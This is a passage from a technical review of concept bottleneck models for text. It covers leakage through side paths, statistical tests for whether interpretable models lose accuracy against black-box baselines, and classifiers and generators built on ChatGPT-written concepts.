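| Concept weight α₁ | Rule weight α₂ | Final accuracy | Concept accuracy | Rule accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 68.63 | 71.76 | 8.35 |
| 100 | 0 | 69.57 | 87.26 | 19.59 |
| 0 | 10 | 67.51 | 26.46 | 67.32 |
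| 100 | 10 | 69.26 | 85.85 | 65.35 |

The final accuracy barely depends on the concepts. It stays within about two points whether the model labels 87% of them correctly or 26%.

The model in the third row never trained on concept labels, and its concept layer was wrong about three times in four. Its rules still predicted the rating correctly 67.32% of the time, two points more than rules built on mostly correct concepts. Its embeddings may well have encoded opinions about food and service that the concept layer failed to identify. But anyone who interpreted the rules by their concept names would have been badly misled, and could not have detected the problem from the rules' accuracy.

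### Measuring reliance on the side path

If a model has a side path, how much does it use it? Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, answer by running the model twice on the same input. In the default mode, it works normally. In the bottleneck mode, they replace whatever the side path carries with a value that does not depend on the input, such as its average over the training data. Only the concepts can then distinguish one input from another. The Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) is the share of inputs for which the two modes give the same prediction:

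SIS = (number of inputs with the same prediction in both modes) / (number of inputs)

At 100%, removing the side path never changes a prediction. At 60%, it changes four in ten. The score is an estimate, and for a measured SIS of 60% on 1,000 test examples, the bound that Debot and Marra use gives a 95% range of about 56% to 64%. (They print a narrower range, 58% to 62%.)

They also turned the score into a training penalty that grows with the distance between the probabilities the two modes assign. A larger weight on this penalty pushes the model to rely less on the side path.

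Their experiments used images, not text. CelebA contains about 200,000 photographs of celebrities, and the task was to predict whether a face is labelled male, young and attractive from other attributes, such as grey hair. These attributes do not contain all the information needed for the prediction. In MNIST-Addition, the model sees two handwritten digits and predicts their sum. The concepts are the digits themselves, which are enough to determine the sum.

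Models trained only for accuracy had low scores on both datasets. They leaned on the side path even in MNIST-Addition, where a suitable predictor could have worked out every answer from the concepts. With the penalty, reliance fell, and the effect on accuracy depended on the task and the predictor:

- On CelebA, accuracy declined as the penalty pushed the models towards the concepts, but some of the reliance was cheap to remove. The most accurate linear model scored 84.94% without the penalty and 84.75% with it. Its largest weights moved from unnamed side-path values to concepts such as grey hair.
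- On MNIST-Addition, models with a neural network after the concepts could give up the side path and stay accurate. Linear models could not. They were either accurate and entirely dependent on it, or independent of it and very inaccurate.

The linear models failed because a side path can supply both information that the concepts lack and combinations of concepts that a simple predictor cannot compute. For example, no weighted sum of two concepts can express the rule that the answer is "yes" when exactly one of them is true. But if the side path carries "the first and not the second" and "the second and not the first", a linear layer only has to add them. Debot and Marra removed one rule-based model's need for such combinations by giving it rules from a decision tree. The model was then almost perfectly accurate on MNIST-Addition with almost no reliance on the side path.

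Their analysis also casts doubt on CLMN's rules. They examined a closely related model in which a network generates a new fuzzy rule for each input, and they count the rule itself as a side path. Suppose five concepts and the correct answer are all true. The network could generate "true if all five hold", "true if the first holds" or simply "true". All three rules give the right answer, but the last doesn't use the concepts, so the network alone determines the answer. CLMN's rule layer works in much the same way, so its average loss of 5.2 points may understate the loss from relying on the concepts alone.

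The same caution applies to the better results of De Santis and colleagues. Their rule model reached 87.20% on CEBaB, only 1.60 points below the black box. A version with a weighted sum of concepts reached 89.34%, slightly above the black box. Unlike their much weaker linear bottleneck, this version uses a neural network to compute new weights for every review. A reader can follow the sum but cannot see why the network produced those weights.

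### The case for a side path

A concept list is almost never complete. Someone has to think of every concept in advance and pay for the labels, and a strict bottleneck discards everything else in the input. Espinosa Zarlenga therefore argues that models for real use need a way to use information their concepts don't capture, and gives the example of bird photographs labelled with only 22 concepts. A strict bottleneck identified 47.61% of the birds, while a model with the same concepts and 500 additional unnamed values identified 73.31% and recognised the concepts almost as well.

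Much the same happens with text. *V-CEM* (De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2025) classified CEBaB reviews as positive, neutral or negative with a frozen backbone. The black box scored 80.20% and a linear bottleneck 63.66%. Replacing the linear predictor with a small neural network raised the bottleneck's score to 72.51%, and concept embeddings raised it to 80.12%. About half of the loss came from the simplicity of the predictor, and embeddings recovered nearly all of the rest. On IMDB film reviews, the linear bottleneck scored 87.30% against 86.98% for the black box, so there was no loss for a side path to recover.

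Espinosa Zarlenga answers the usual objection, that a side path makes a model's explanation incomplete, by arguing that a partial explanation is still useful and that the strict alternative explains no more while being much less accurate. In the bird model with 500 unnamed values, an average of 4.31 of the five largest weights for each species matched those in the strict bottleneck. Two strict bottlenecks trained from different random starts shared 4.45. This is good evidence that the bird model with unnamed values and the strict bottleneck use the named concepts in similar ways. It is weaker evidence that a reader can follow the decision, since the 26 extra points of accuracy depend on the unnamed values, and hundreds of small weights can add up. The same choice arises in larger models, and Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters, has a residual term beside its concepts.

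A side path can also stop a model from responding to corrections, as Koh and colleagues expected. When De Santis and colleagues added random noise to the inputs and then corrected the concepts by hand, the model with ordinary concept embeddings barely responded, because the embeddings still contained the noisy input. Espinosa Zarlenga found that some models with side paths stop responding when the concept list is incomplete, and restored the response by adding a training loss that penalises wrong answers when the model is given the true concepts.

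V-CEM, from De Santis and colleagues, instead pulls every embedding of a concept towards one of two learned vectors during training, one for "present" and one for "absent". A correction replaces the whole embedding with one of these vectors, which removes the input's influence on that concept. On CEBaB, V-CEM scored 79.62%, half a point below ordinary concept embeddings, and it responded to corrections about as well as a strict bottleneck.

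## What a gap of one percentage point can show

The BERT version of CLMN scored 0.23 percentage points below plain BERT. The released CEBaB test set has 1,689 reviews (Tan and colleagues list 1,685), so 0.23 points is about four reviews. If Yang also tested on the 500 Yelp test reviews in the enlarged data, the gap is about five reviews. A full percentage point on the CEBaB test set is about 17 reviews. Gaps this small can arise by chance from the choice of test reviews and the randomness of training.

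### The error in a single accuracy

Researchers want to know how often a model is right about restaurant reviews in general, but they can only test it on a sample. Another 1,689 reviews would have given a slightly different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats test questions as random draws from a much larger, unseen population of questions. The standard error, the typical distance between the measured accuracy *p* and the accuracy in that population, is then

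SE = √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

For an accuracy of 69% on 1,689 reviews, the standard error is √(0.69 × 0.31 / 1,689), or 1.1 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 2.2 points, to each side, so a measured accuracy of 69% is compatible with a true accuracy of about 66.8% to 71.2%.

The factor 1.96 comes from the central limit theorem, which applies to large samples. The position paper *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* argues that intervals based on the theorem suit tests with thousands of examples but usually far understate the uncertainty on small ones. Tan and colleagues' original IMDB test set has only 50 reviews, so even the standard formula gives an accuracy of 80% a margin of 11 percentage points in each direction.

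### Two models on the same reviews

The black-box baseline and the interpretable model were tested on the same reviews, so an unusually easy set of reviews raises both scores and changes the gap between them little. The formula for separate test sets therefore overstates the error in the gap. If each model's score has a standard error of 1.1 points, that formula gives the gap a standard error of √(1.1² + 1.1²), or about 1.6 points, and a 95% interval of about ±3.1 points.

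A paired test takes account of this by using only the reviews on which one model is right and the other wrong. Let *b* be the number that only the baseline gets right and *c* the number that only the interpretable model gets right. The accuracy gap is (*c* − *b*)/*n*. McNemar's test, which Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, describe as the standard test for comparing classifiers on paired data, uses the statistic

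χ² = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*)

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, meaning that two equally accurate models would produce a split this uneven less than 5% of the time.

Suppose plain BERT and CLMN differ in correctness on about 10% of the 1,689 reviews, with 86 that only BERT gets right and 82 that only CLMN gets right. The gap is four reviews, and χ² is 16/168, or about 0.1. Equally accurate models would produce a split at least this uneven about three times in four. The gap would be significant only if the 168 reviews split at least as unevenly as 97 to 71, a gap of 1.5 percentage points.

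On 50 reviews, the same 10% is only five reviews. If all five favoured the same model, the gap would be ten points, but an exact version of the test would still give a probability of 6%, just short of significance.

The standard error of the paired gap depends mainly on *D*, the share of reviews on which exactly one model is right:

SE(gap) ≈ √( *D* / *n* ), where *D* = (*b* + *c*) / *n*

If *D* is 10%, the standard error is √(0.10 / 1,689), or 0.77 points, and the 95% interval is about ±1.5 points. CLMN's gap of −0.23 points would then be compatible with anything from a loss of 1.7 points to a gain of 1.3.

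The 10% is an assumption and may be too low. Accuracies of 69.49% and 69.26% are consistent with any *D* from 0.23% to 61%. Card and colleagues fitted a formula for agreement between ten strong models on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks. At 69% accuracy, it predicts that two equally accurate models will differ in correctness on about 19% of examples, which would widen the interval to ±2.1 points. The 19% is an extrapolation, because the GLUE models were mostly far more accurate than 69%, and two versions of BERT trained on the same reviews may agree more than unrelated models do.

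### Reviews that come in families

These formulas also assume that the test reviews are independent, but CEBaB's test set contains groups of near-duplicates. Abraham and colleagues kept each original review and all its rewrites together in the training, tuning or test set so that no model is tested on a rewrite of a review it trained on.

Of the 2,299 families, 1,755 went into training, which leaves about 544 for tuning and testing, with roughly 270 in the test set. A model that gets an original wrong may well get several of its rewrites wrong too, and those errors would not be independent evidence.

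Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error. For a gap between two models, let *d*(*i*) be 1 if only the interpretable model gets review *i* right, −1 if only the baseline does, and 0 otherwise. With *d̄* as the average, the clustered formula adds a term for every ordered pair of different reviews in the same family:

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/*n*²) · Σ (*d*(*i*) − *d̄*)(*d*(*j*) − *d̄*)

If the differences within a family are unrelated, the extra terms roughly cancel. If their correlation is 0.1 and each family has about six reviews, the interval grows from ±1.5 points to ±1.9. Nobody has published this correlation for the CEBaB models. On three real benchmarks with grouped questions, Miller found that clustering multiplied the standard error of a single score by 1.10, 1.88 and 3.05.

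### Why "not significant" does not mean "equal"

A test can miss a real difference because it has too few examples. Its power is the probability that it detects a difference of a given size, and researchers usually aim for 80%. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), an audit of systems that answer questions about videos, gives the smallest gap that a paired test detects with that power:

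minimum detectable gap = (1.96 + 0.84) · √( *D* / *n* )

With *D* = 10% and 1,689 reviews, this is 2.2 points. The test can detect smaller losses but misses them more often, and it would miss a true loss of one point about three times in four. The audit concludes that a report of "no significant difference" between two ways of selecting video frames "establishes very little" when the test has 200 questions.

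Card and colleagues work through a similar case with 500 test examples, 10% disagreement and a true difference of two points. The power is about 25%. When the result is significant, the observed gap is on average 1.9 times the true difference, because only an unusually large gap can reach significance. With 2,000 examples, the power rises to nearly 80% and the average significant gap falls to 1.1 times the true difference.

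Small test sets are common in language research. MRPC, a GLUE task on whether two sentences have the same meaning, has 1,725 test examples, about as many as CEBaB. Card and colleagues estimated that MRPC could reliably detect improvements of 1.62 points or more over the best model of the time, but papers claiming an improvement on it reported an average gain of 0.63 points. They also estimated that only 46% of 57 claimed improvements on GLUE tasks came from tests with adequate statistical power.

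Most of this literature concerns claims that a new model is better, which are harder to support when a test has low power. Low power makes a claim of "no loss" easier to support, because a smaller test set is less likely to show a significant difference between the interpretable model and its baseline. A researcher could therefore support the claim simply by testing on fewer reviews.

### The non-inferiority margin

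Medical researchers face the same problem when they want to show that a cheaper or gentler treatment works about as well as the standard one. Before they see the results, they choose a non-inferiority margin, which is the largest loss they would consider too small to matter. The new treatment passes only if the data rule out a loss larger than the margin.

For an accuracy gap *g* and a margin *m*, a one-sided test at the 5% level requires

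*g* − 1.645 · SE(gap) > −*m*

CLMN's BERT version has a gap of −0.23 points. With *D* = 10%, the left side is −0.23 − 1.645 × 0.77, or −1.5 points. The model would pass with a margin of two points and fail with a margin of one, so anyone who chose the margin after seeing this result could decide whether the model passed.

The same inequality gives the number of reviews needed. Suppose the interpretable model is truly as accurate as its baseline. The observed gap then varies around zero, and in 80% of experiments it will be above −0.842 standard errors. To pass in all of those experiments, the model needs a margin of at least 0.842 + 1.645 = 2.487 standard errors. Substituting √(*D*/*n*) for the standard error and solving for *n* gives

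*n* = 2.487² · *D* / *m*²

For *D* = 0.10 and *m* = 0.01, *n* is about 6,200. The table compares this result with those for other disagreement rates. Its middle columns are for a test set of 1,689 independent reviews.

| Reviews on which only one model is right | 95% interval for the gap | Smallest gap detected with 80% power | Reviews needed to rule out a one-point loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | ±1.1 points | 1.5 points | 3,100 |
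| 10% | ±1.5 points | 2.2 points | 6,200 |
| 19% | ±2.1 points | 3.0 points | 11,700 |

With 1,689 reviews and 10% disagreement, a model exactly as good as its baseline would pass the one-point test only a little more than a third of the time. If the model were truly half a point worse, which is still within the margin, the test would need almost 25,000 reviews to give it an 80% chance of passing, more than CEBaB contains in total. Larger test sets, such as the 390,965 examples in GLUE's duplicate-question task, lack human concept labels.

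*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a closely related method. It compares models in pairs and tests whether the difference lies within equivalence bounds. An equivalence test checks for changes in both directions, whereas a non-inferiority test checks only for losses.

### Training the same model twice

The calculations so far treat each model as fixed, but a claim about BERT with a concept layer applies to a design. Training the same design twice gives two different models, because the new layers start from random weights and the training examples arrive in a random order. The two models get slightly different scores on the same test set.

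The papers report little about the size of this variation. Tan and colleagues averaged six runs and plotted confidence intervals for one comparison, but printed no standard deviations for their scores. Yang mentions no repeated runs. Abraham and colleagues averaged five runs and gave no spread for their classification scores. They did give one for the effect of changing the food in a review from bad to good, which raised their fine-tuned BERT's predicted rating by an average of 1.90 stars, with a standard deviation of only 0.03 across runs. But an average over many reviews can be this stable even when individual predictions change from run to run.

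The best available figure for accuracy on CEBaB comes from De Santis and colleagues, whose black box had a standard deviation of 0.75 points over five runs. It is a rough guide at most, because their backbone was frozen and they predicted fewer classes. Fine-tuning all of BERT's weights could well produce more variation. If both models vary by σ from run to run and the researchers train each one *R* times, the standard error this adds to the gap is

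SE(runs) = σ · √( 2 / *R* )

For σ = 0.75, the 95% interval for the gap between two models is ±2.1 points with one run per model and ±0.85 points with six. Even with six runs, RoBERTa's loss of 0.38 points in Tan and colleagues' experiment would be too small to distinguish from noise. Six runs would be far too few to detect a one-point gap for De Santis and colleagues' linear bottleneck, whose standard deviation is 9.71 points.

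More runs do not remove the error that comes from the choice of test reviews. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) separates this kind of error from prediction noise, which arises because a model that generates text can answer the same question differently each time. Prediction noise was typically larger than the noise from the choice of questions, and averaging it away made it possible to detect differences several times smaller. A fine-tuned classifier normally gives the same answer every time, so its main source of such noise is training. In one of Miller's examples, where question difficulty is evenly spread, averaging six answers per question reduces the variance by five ninths. More answers can bring the reduction to at most two thirds, and reducing the variance further requires more questions.

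### Same backbones, different baselines

Tan et al. and Yang both trained ordinary versions of the same four backbones on an enlarged CEBaB. These models have no concept layer, so the two sets of accuracies should be close.

| Backbone | Baseline, Tan and colleagues | Baseline, Yang | Difference between baselines | Gap of CLMN's final output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 43.34 | 47.54 | +4.20 | −0.35 |
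| GPT-2 | 67.26 | 63.39 | −3.87 | +0.21 |
| BERT | 71.81 | 69.49 | −2.32 | −0.23 |
| RoBERTa | 73.12 | 71.21 | −1.91 | +0.35 |

The baselines differ by 1.9 to 4.2 points, at least five times as much as CLMN differs from its own baseline. The published settings do not explain the difference between baselines. Both papers used a limit of 512 tokens, batches of eight reviews and the same learning rate for each backbone. The main stated difference is that Yang trained for 25 passes through the data, and Tan and colleagues for at most 20.

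Different test reviews might explain part of the difference between the two papers' scores. But the same model's scores on two test sets with no reviews in common would rarely differ by more than about 3.4 points, and the scores for GPT-2 and the LSTM differ by more than that. Variation between training runs, or unreported details of the code, probably contributed. Whatever the cause, comparing an interpretable model's score from one paper with a black box's score from the other does not measure the effect of interpretability.

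### Choosing the best of many settings

Tan and colleagues did not say which reviews they used to choose the best of their five values of γ, the weight on predicting concepts correctly. The test score is a fair estimate for the chosen model if they used the tuning set, but it is probably too high if they used the test set.

Suppose all five values of γ are equally good and the measured accuracies differ only because of training noise, with a standard deviation of 0.75 points per run. On average, the best of five single runs will be 0.87 points above the true accuracy. If each score is an average of six runs, the excess falls to 0.36 points, which is still about as large as RoBERTa's whole loss of accuracy on CEBaB. The MixUp version adds another weight with five values, making 25 combinations and raising the expected excess to 0.6 points, even with six-run averages. This excess would favour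 the interpretable model.

Yang chose CLMN's settings after "several rounds of parameter tuning". In the published results for BERT, the final output of four versions with different weights for concepts and rules ranged from 1.98 points below the baseline to 0.08 points above it. The weights can therefore determine whether CLMN scores above or below the baseline. Yang did not simply choose the version with the highest score, since the one adopted was 0.23 points below the baseline.

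### Combining several comparisons

All six gaps for pretrained backbones in Tan and colleagues' original experiments were losses. If the concept layer had no effect, six gaps in the same direction would occur by chance about 3% of the time, so the pattern is better evidence of a loss than most of the individual gaps. This calculation assumes that the comparisons are independent, but three used one set of test reviews and three used the other, so an unusual set of reviews could have affected several gaps at once.

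The same issue limits the evidence from CLMN's four final-output gaps, which average about zero. With 10% disagreement and independent errors, averaging the four gaps would halve the standard error to 0.38 points, which is small enough to rule out a one-point loss. If the errors were perfectly correlated, averaging would not reduce the standard error, and a loss of up to 1.3 points would remain possible. The actual correlation is probably between these extremes, and neither calculation includes variation from training.

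An average over datasets should also account for their sizes. RoBERTa lost 0.38 points on CEBaB's 1,685 test reviews and 1.77 on IMDB's 50. The simple average of these losses is 1.08 points, but weighting by the number of reviews gives 0.42. The separate gaps still matter, because even in the weighted average a gain on one kind of text could offset a large loss on another.

Running several significance tests raises the chance of a false positive. Among eight independent comparisons with no true difference, the chance that at least one looks significant at the 5% level is 34%. Researchers can correct for this by requiring stronger evidence from each test. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software package for such calculations, reanalysed a public comparison of several models and found that, after correction, a third of the gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not significant.

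### What a convincing report of "no loss" would contain

The researchers would fix the margin before testing and explain why a loss of that size would not matter to users. For a one-point margin, they would need at least 6,200 test reviews under the 10% assumption, and more if the reviews came in families. They would try the same number of settings for each model, choose the best on separate tuning data, and train each model several times with the chosen settings. They would compare the score of the output that passes through the readable part.

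Miller recommends reporting the number of questions and groups, a standard error for each score, and the paired difference with its confidence interval. The researchers should also publish the score of every training run and each model's answer to each review, because without those answers nobody else can calculate *b* and *c*. Such careful reporting is still unusual. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40% to 60% too small.

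That paper also describes two checks on the experiment. One is a null test, which compares two samples of the same model and should find no difference. Here, the researchers could train the black-box baseline twice as many times as planned, split the runs into two groups and compare them. The other is a positive control, which tests a known difference, such as one between the baseline and a copy made a few points worse. If the method finds a loss in the null test or fails to find one in the positive control, its result for the interpretable model is weak evidence.

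Suppose such an experiment used 6,200 independent reviews, enough training runs to make the noise from training negligible, and models that disagreed on 10% of the reviews. An observed gap of −0.1 points would have a lower bound of −0.8, which would rule out a one-point loss, but a gap of −0.5 would have a lower bound of −1.2 and leave a one-point loss possible.

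## Concept layers with machine-written concepts

On the original CEBaB data, Tan and colleagues' bottleneck had only four concepts. In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT write hundreds of concepts for each task. Nobody has to label the concepts by hand, so the method can use far larger datasets than CEBaB. The resulting classifiers' scores ranged from 1.85 points below their black-box baselines to 2.32 points above.

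### From class names to concept scores

Sun and colleagues used four datasets. SST2 contains sentences from film reviews, and Yelp Polarity contains reviews of businesses. Both tasks are to classify texts as positive or negative. AG News contains short news articles on four topics. DBpedia contains encyclopedia entries about 14 kinds of thing, such as companies, artists and plants. Yelp Polarity and DBpedia each have 560,000 training texts.

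The researchers got the concepts by sending ChatGPT one request per class. For negative film reviews, they gave four example features, including "Flat or one-dimensional characters", and asked for 100 more. The final lists had 208 concepts for SST2, 248 for Yelp, 216 for AG News and 476 for DBpedia.

Next, a sentence-embedding model *E* turned every text and every concept into a vector, so that phrases with similar meanings get similar vectors. The score of concept *c* for text *x* is the dot product of the two:

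*S*(*c*, *x*) = *E*(*c*) · *E*(*x*)

Scoring all of DBpedia took 1.7 hours, whereas labelling just 1,000 of its texts with the language model Llama 3 8B took 8.8 hours.

Similarity is a crude guide to what a text says, so the researchers then corrected the scores. They set a score to zero unless it was positive and ChatGPT had written the concept for the text's true class. The table shows this rule applied, with invented scores, to a negative review that praises the lobster but complains about the prices.

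| Concept | Class it was written for | Score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overpriced | Negative | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Rude staff | Negative | −0.05 | 0 |
| Delicious food | Positive | 0.50 | 0 |

The backbone and a concept layer, with one neuron per concept, then learn to reproduce the corrected scores from the text. The network sets negative activations to zero, and a linear layer learns to predict the class from the resulting activations. A penalty on the size of its weights pushes many of them to exactly zero, so each class depends on fewer concepts. The finished model does not use the true class when it classifies a new text.

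### Accuracy on four datasets

Sun and colleagues tested RoBERTa, GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with about two billion weights. The table gives accuracies in percent and gaps in percentage points. The GPT-2 and Gemma figures are for the version with the sparse linear layer.

| Backbone | Dataset | Black-box baseline | Gap without correction | Accuracy with correction | Gap with correction |
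|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | SST2 | 94.62 | −4.50 | 94.07 | −0.55 |
| RoBERTa | Yelp | 97.78 | −4.66 | 98.06 | +0.28 |
| RoBERTa | AG News | 95.08 | −4.99 | 94.53 | −0.55 |
| RoBERTa | DBpedia | 99.17 | −0.86 | 99.28 | +0.11 |
| GPT-2 | SST2 | 91.54 | −3.07 | 90.72 | −0.82 |
| GPT-2 | Yelp | 97.62 | −4.36 | 97.26 | −0.36 |
| GPT-2 | AG News | 94.46 | −5.34 | 92.61 | −1.85 |
| GPT-2 | DBpedia | 99.11 | −1.59 | 99.16 | +0.05 |
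| Gemma 2 | SST2 | 96.10 | not reported | 96.16 | +0.06 |
| Gemma 2 | Yelp | 96.29 | not reported | 98.61 | +2.32 |
| Gemma 2 | AG News | 95.38 | not reported | 94.59 | −0.79 |
| Gemma 2 | DBpedia | 99.27 | not reported | 99.34 | +0.07 |

The largest gain, for Gemma on Yelp, probably reflects a weak baseline, since plain Gemma scored lower there than the much smaller RoBERTa and GPT-2. The other 11 gaps average −0.4 points.

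Some of these test sets are large enough to rule out a one-point loss. The standard Yelp test set has 38,000 reviews. RoBERTa's two versions each got about 2% of them wrong, so at most 4.2% of the reviews can be ones that only one version got right. The 95% confidence interval for the accuracy gap is therefore no wider than ±0.2 points. DBpedia's test set is even larger. On SST2, RoBERTa's loss is only ten of 1,821 sentences, which could easily be chance. GPT-2's loss on AG News is about 140 of 7,600 articles, which is too many to be explained by which articles were in the test set. These estimates don't account for variation between training runs, because the paper gives only one score per model.

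The researchers also built a baseline similar to earlier concept models, including Tan and colleagues', using concept labels from Llama 3 on 1,000 texts per dataset. With RoBERTa, their own method scored higher than this baseline on all four datasets with the correction, but lower on three of them without it. They write, however, that their method significantly outperforms the baseline even without the correction.

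### What the correction does to the concepts

The near-match with the black box depends on the correction, which added 3.6 points on average for RoBERTa. The correction gives the concept model no extra human labels, because the baseline also trains on the true classes. But it makes the target concept scores depend on the class. For every negative Yelp review, the target for every positive concept is zero, regardless of the review's content. In the lobster example, the network is trained to treat a negative review that praises the food as not containing "Delicious food". The neuron therefore learns something closer to "this review is positive and resembles praise for food".

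This is leakage, because the concept's value carries information about the class that its name does not. An earlier version of the work, *Crafting Large Language Models for Enhanced Interpretability* (2024), says the correction draws on ChatGPT's knowledge, but the rule also needs each text's true class. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reports that class-dependent concept labels cause leakage in image models too.

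The neurons still seem to capture a good part of what their names describe. When Sun and colleagues removed the concept "Overpriced" from the Yelp model, its predictions for 2,726 test reviews changed from negative to positive. A separate language model classified 79% of these reviews as describing something as overpriced. In one of them, "Amazing flavors" and "Generous portion sizes" had already been active and now determined the prediction, so the training had not completely suppressed positive concepts in negative reviews.

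Crowdworkers also rated how well concept names fitted the five texts that activated each neuron most. The average rating was 4.12 out of 5, compared with 2.75 for the rival model. But they saw only the five most active neurons per dataset, or 20 of 1,148 concepts. Even these names can fit loosely. For example, one of the top texts for "Great chemistry between actors" praises Hayek's performance as Frida and mentions no other actor.

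### Why hundreds of concepts lose less than four

A longer list of concepts can cover more of what matters in a text. Food, service, ambiance and noise would help little with a review of a car mechanic, whereas ChatGPT's instructions for Yelp named 12 categories, from food to financial services.

Adding more concepts also lets more information through, whatever the concepts are called. Suppose the backbone's vector contains two numbers, *a* and *b*, and two meaningless "concepts" compute 2*a* + *b* and *a* − *b*. Adding the two gives 3*a*, from which a linear layer can recover *a* and then *b*. The layer can therefore compute anything that a linear layer on the original vector could, which it could not do with only one of the concepts.

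Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, a paper on image classifiers, proved a general version. Take a vector *z* of *d* numbers, a linear classifier on *z* with weights *w*, and a layer of *k* concepts, each a random weighted sum of the numbers in *z*. The best linear classifier on the random concepts approximates the original one with an expected squared error of at most

λ · (1 − *k*/*d*) · ‖*w*‖² if *k* < *d*, and 0 if *k* ≥ *d*

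where λ is the largest variance of *z* in any direction. For a backbone with 768 numbers per text, such as GPT-2, the factor (1 − *k*/*d*) is 0.99 with four concepts, 0.73 with 208 and 0.38 with 476. It reaches zero at 768.

The theorem does not apply exactly to Sun and colleagues' model, because that model trains its concept layer and discards negative activations. The Yelp and CEBaB experiments also differ in more than the number of concepts. Classifying reviews as positive or negative is easier than predicting one of five star ratings, and Yelp has over 300 times as many training reviews as the small version of CEBaB.

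The extra capacity makes a model harder to read. Explanations usually list the five concepts that contributed most, but hundreds of small contributions can together outweigh them. Srivastava and colleagues tested this on three earlier bird-species classifiers by deleting all but the five largest weights for each species. Between 49% and 98% of the predictions changed. In their own model, which they trained to use about five concepts per species, 0.12% changed. They recommend reporting the number of effective concepts (NEC), the average number of non-zero weights per class. Sun and colleagues' accuracy tables do not include NEC.

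Long machine-written lists can also produce circular explanations. When the DBpedia model classified an Italian composer as an artist, its top five concepts included "the artist's born date", "The artist's cultural significance" and "The artist's enduring legacy", all of which already contain the predicted class in their names.

### Random and meaningless concepts

To test whether meaningful concepts improve accuracy, *Learning Concise and Descriptive Attributes for Visual Recognition* (2023) compared features written by GPT-3 with phrases of one to five random English words on bird images. With 512 concepts, the model using random phrases was just as accurate.

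Srivastava and colleagues ran a stricter control, an untrained concept layer with random weights. They compared it with their own model and with the label-free concept bottleneck, an earlier image model. The table gives percent accuracy on bird images and on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday images. Values labeled "5 to 30" are accuracies averaged over six settings of the number of effective concepts.

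| Concept layer | Birds, NEC 5 | Birds, NEC 5 to 30 | ImageNet, NEC 5 | ImageNet, NEC 5 to 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 68.91 | 73.44 | 41.49 | 61.97 |
| Label-free bottleneck | 53.51 | 69.11 | 60.30 | 67.92 |
| Srivastava and colleagues | 75.79 | 75.82 | 73.15 | 73.98 |

On the bird dataset, the random layer beat the label-free bottleneck. On ImageNet, the random layer came within six points of the bottleneck on average, but fell 19 points behind when each class could use only five concepts. Limiting the number of concepts per class therefore makes it harder for a model to be accurate with meaningless ones.

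The label-free bottleneck is relevant here because Sun and colleagues' method also uses a machine-written concept list and embedding scores, and trains its concept layer with the same similarity function. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* found another sign of leakage in the label-free bottleneck. Replacing predicted concepts with their true values should help a model, as it did for three others, but it sharply lowered the label-free bottleneck's accuracy. The final layer had learned to predict the class from the exact activations.

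A text classifier with hundreds of concepts can therefore match its baseline without relying on what the concepts mean. Sun and colleagues' accuracy tables include no control with random phrases as concepts, and such phrases would probably do well with their correction. If someone assigned random phrases to the positive and negative classes, the correction would still set the score of every phrase from the wrong class to zero, and the concept layer would learn the class from that pattern.

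*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) proposes another test for leakage. The test starts with the concepts least related to the answer and predicts the answer from them twice, once with their true values and once with the model's. If the model's values predict the answer better, they leak information about it. The test needs true concept labels, which machine-written lists usually lack.

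### Generating text

A few concepts cannot carry all the information a model needs to choose the next word. Sun and colleagues' text generator therefore has a set of unnamed neurons alongside its concept layer. The generator's concepts are the classes of each dataset, so the AG News version has four, one for each topic.

To keep the side path from encoding the same information as the concepts, the researchers used adversarial training. They trained a small classifier to predict the concept from the unnamed neurons, and trained those neurons to make the concept hard to predict. This made the concepts much better at controlling the output. When the researchers turned one concept up and the others off, Llama 3 8B wrote text of the intended class 76% to 95% of the time, depending on the dataset, compared with 21% to 69% without the adversarial training.

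The table compares fluency using the perplexity that the original Llama 3 8B assigns to texts each model wrote without a prompt. Each cell gives the concept model's perplexity, then that of the same backbone fine-tuned without concepts. Lower is better.

| Backbone | SST2 | Yelp | AG News | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 116.22 / 84.70 | 13.03 / 6.62 | 18.25 / 12.52 | 37.59 / 41.50 |
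| Llama 2 13B | 78.86 / 31.29 | 17.05 / 11.56 | 30.61 / 22.99 | 45.72 / 29.04 |
| Mistral 7B | 55.25 / 32.70 | 14.81 / 8.86 | 23.22 / 21.78 | 14.93 / 25.19 |

The concept model had higher (worse) perplexity in 10 of 12 comparisons, and the median change across all 12 was a 47% increase. Sun and colleagues call the Llama 3 results similar, arguing that text that isn't fluent can quickly reach a perplexity of about 500. But they measured perplexity on text the models generated, whereas the usual test measures how well a model predicts text written by others. A model that repeats stock phrases could therefore score well on their measure. The results suggest that the concept models write readable text, but don't show how much predictive accuracy was lost.

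### The Standard Interpretable Model

Barbiero used the ordinary kind of perplexity to test concept-based language models trained from scratch. The underlying theory, the Standard Interpretable Model, sets three requirements:

- The model and its user must agree on what each concept means.
- The output must not change unless a concept changes.
- The model must combine the concepts in a way the user can follow, such as a weighted sum.

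These requirements can reduce accuracy. If *Z* is the backbone's vector, *C* the concepts computed from it, *Ŷ* the prediction and *Y* the right answer, then

*I*(*Y*; *Ŷ*) ≤ *I*(*Y*; *C*) ≤ *I*(*Y*; *Z*)

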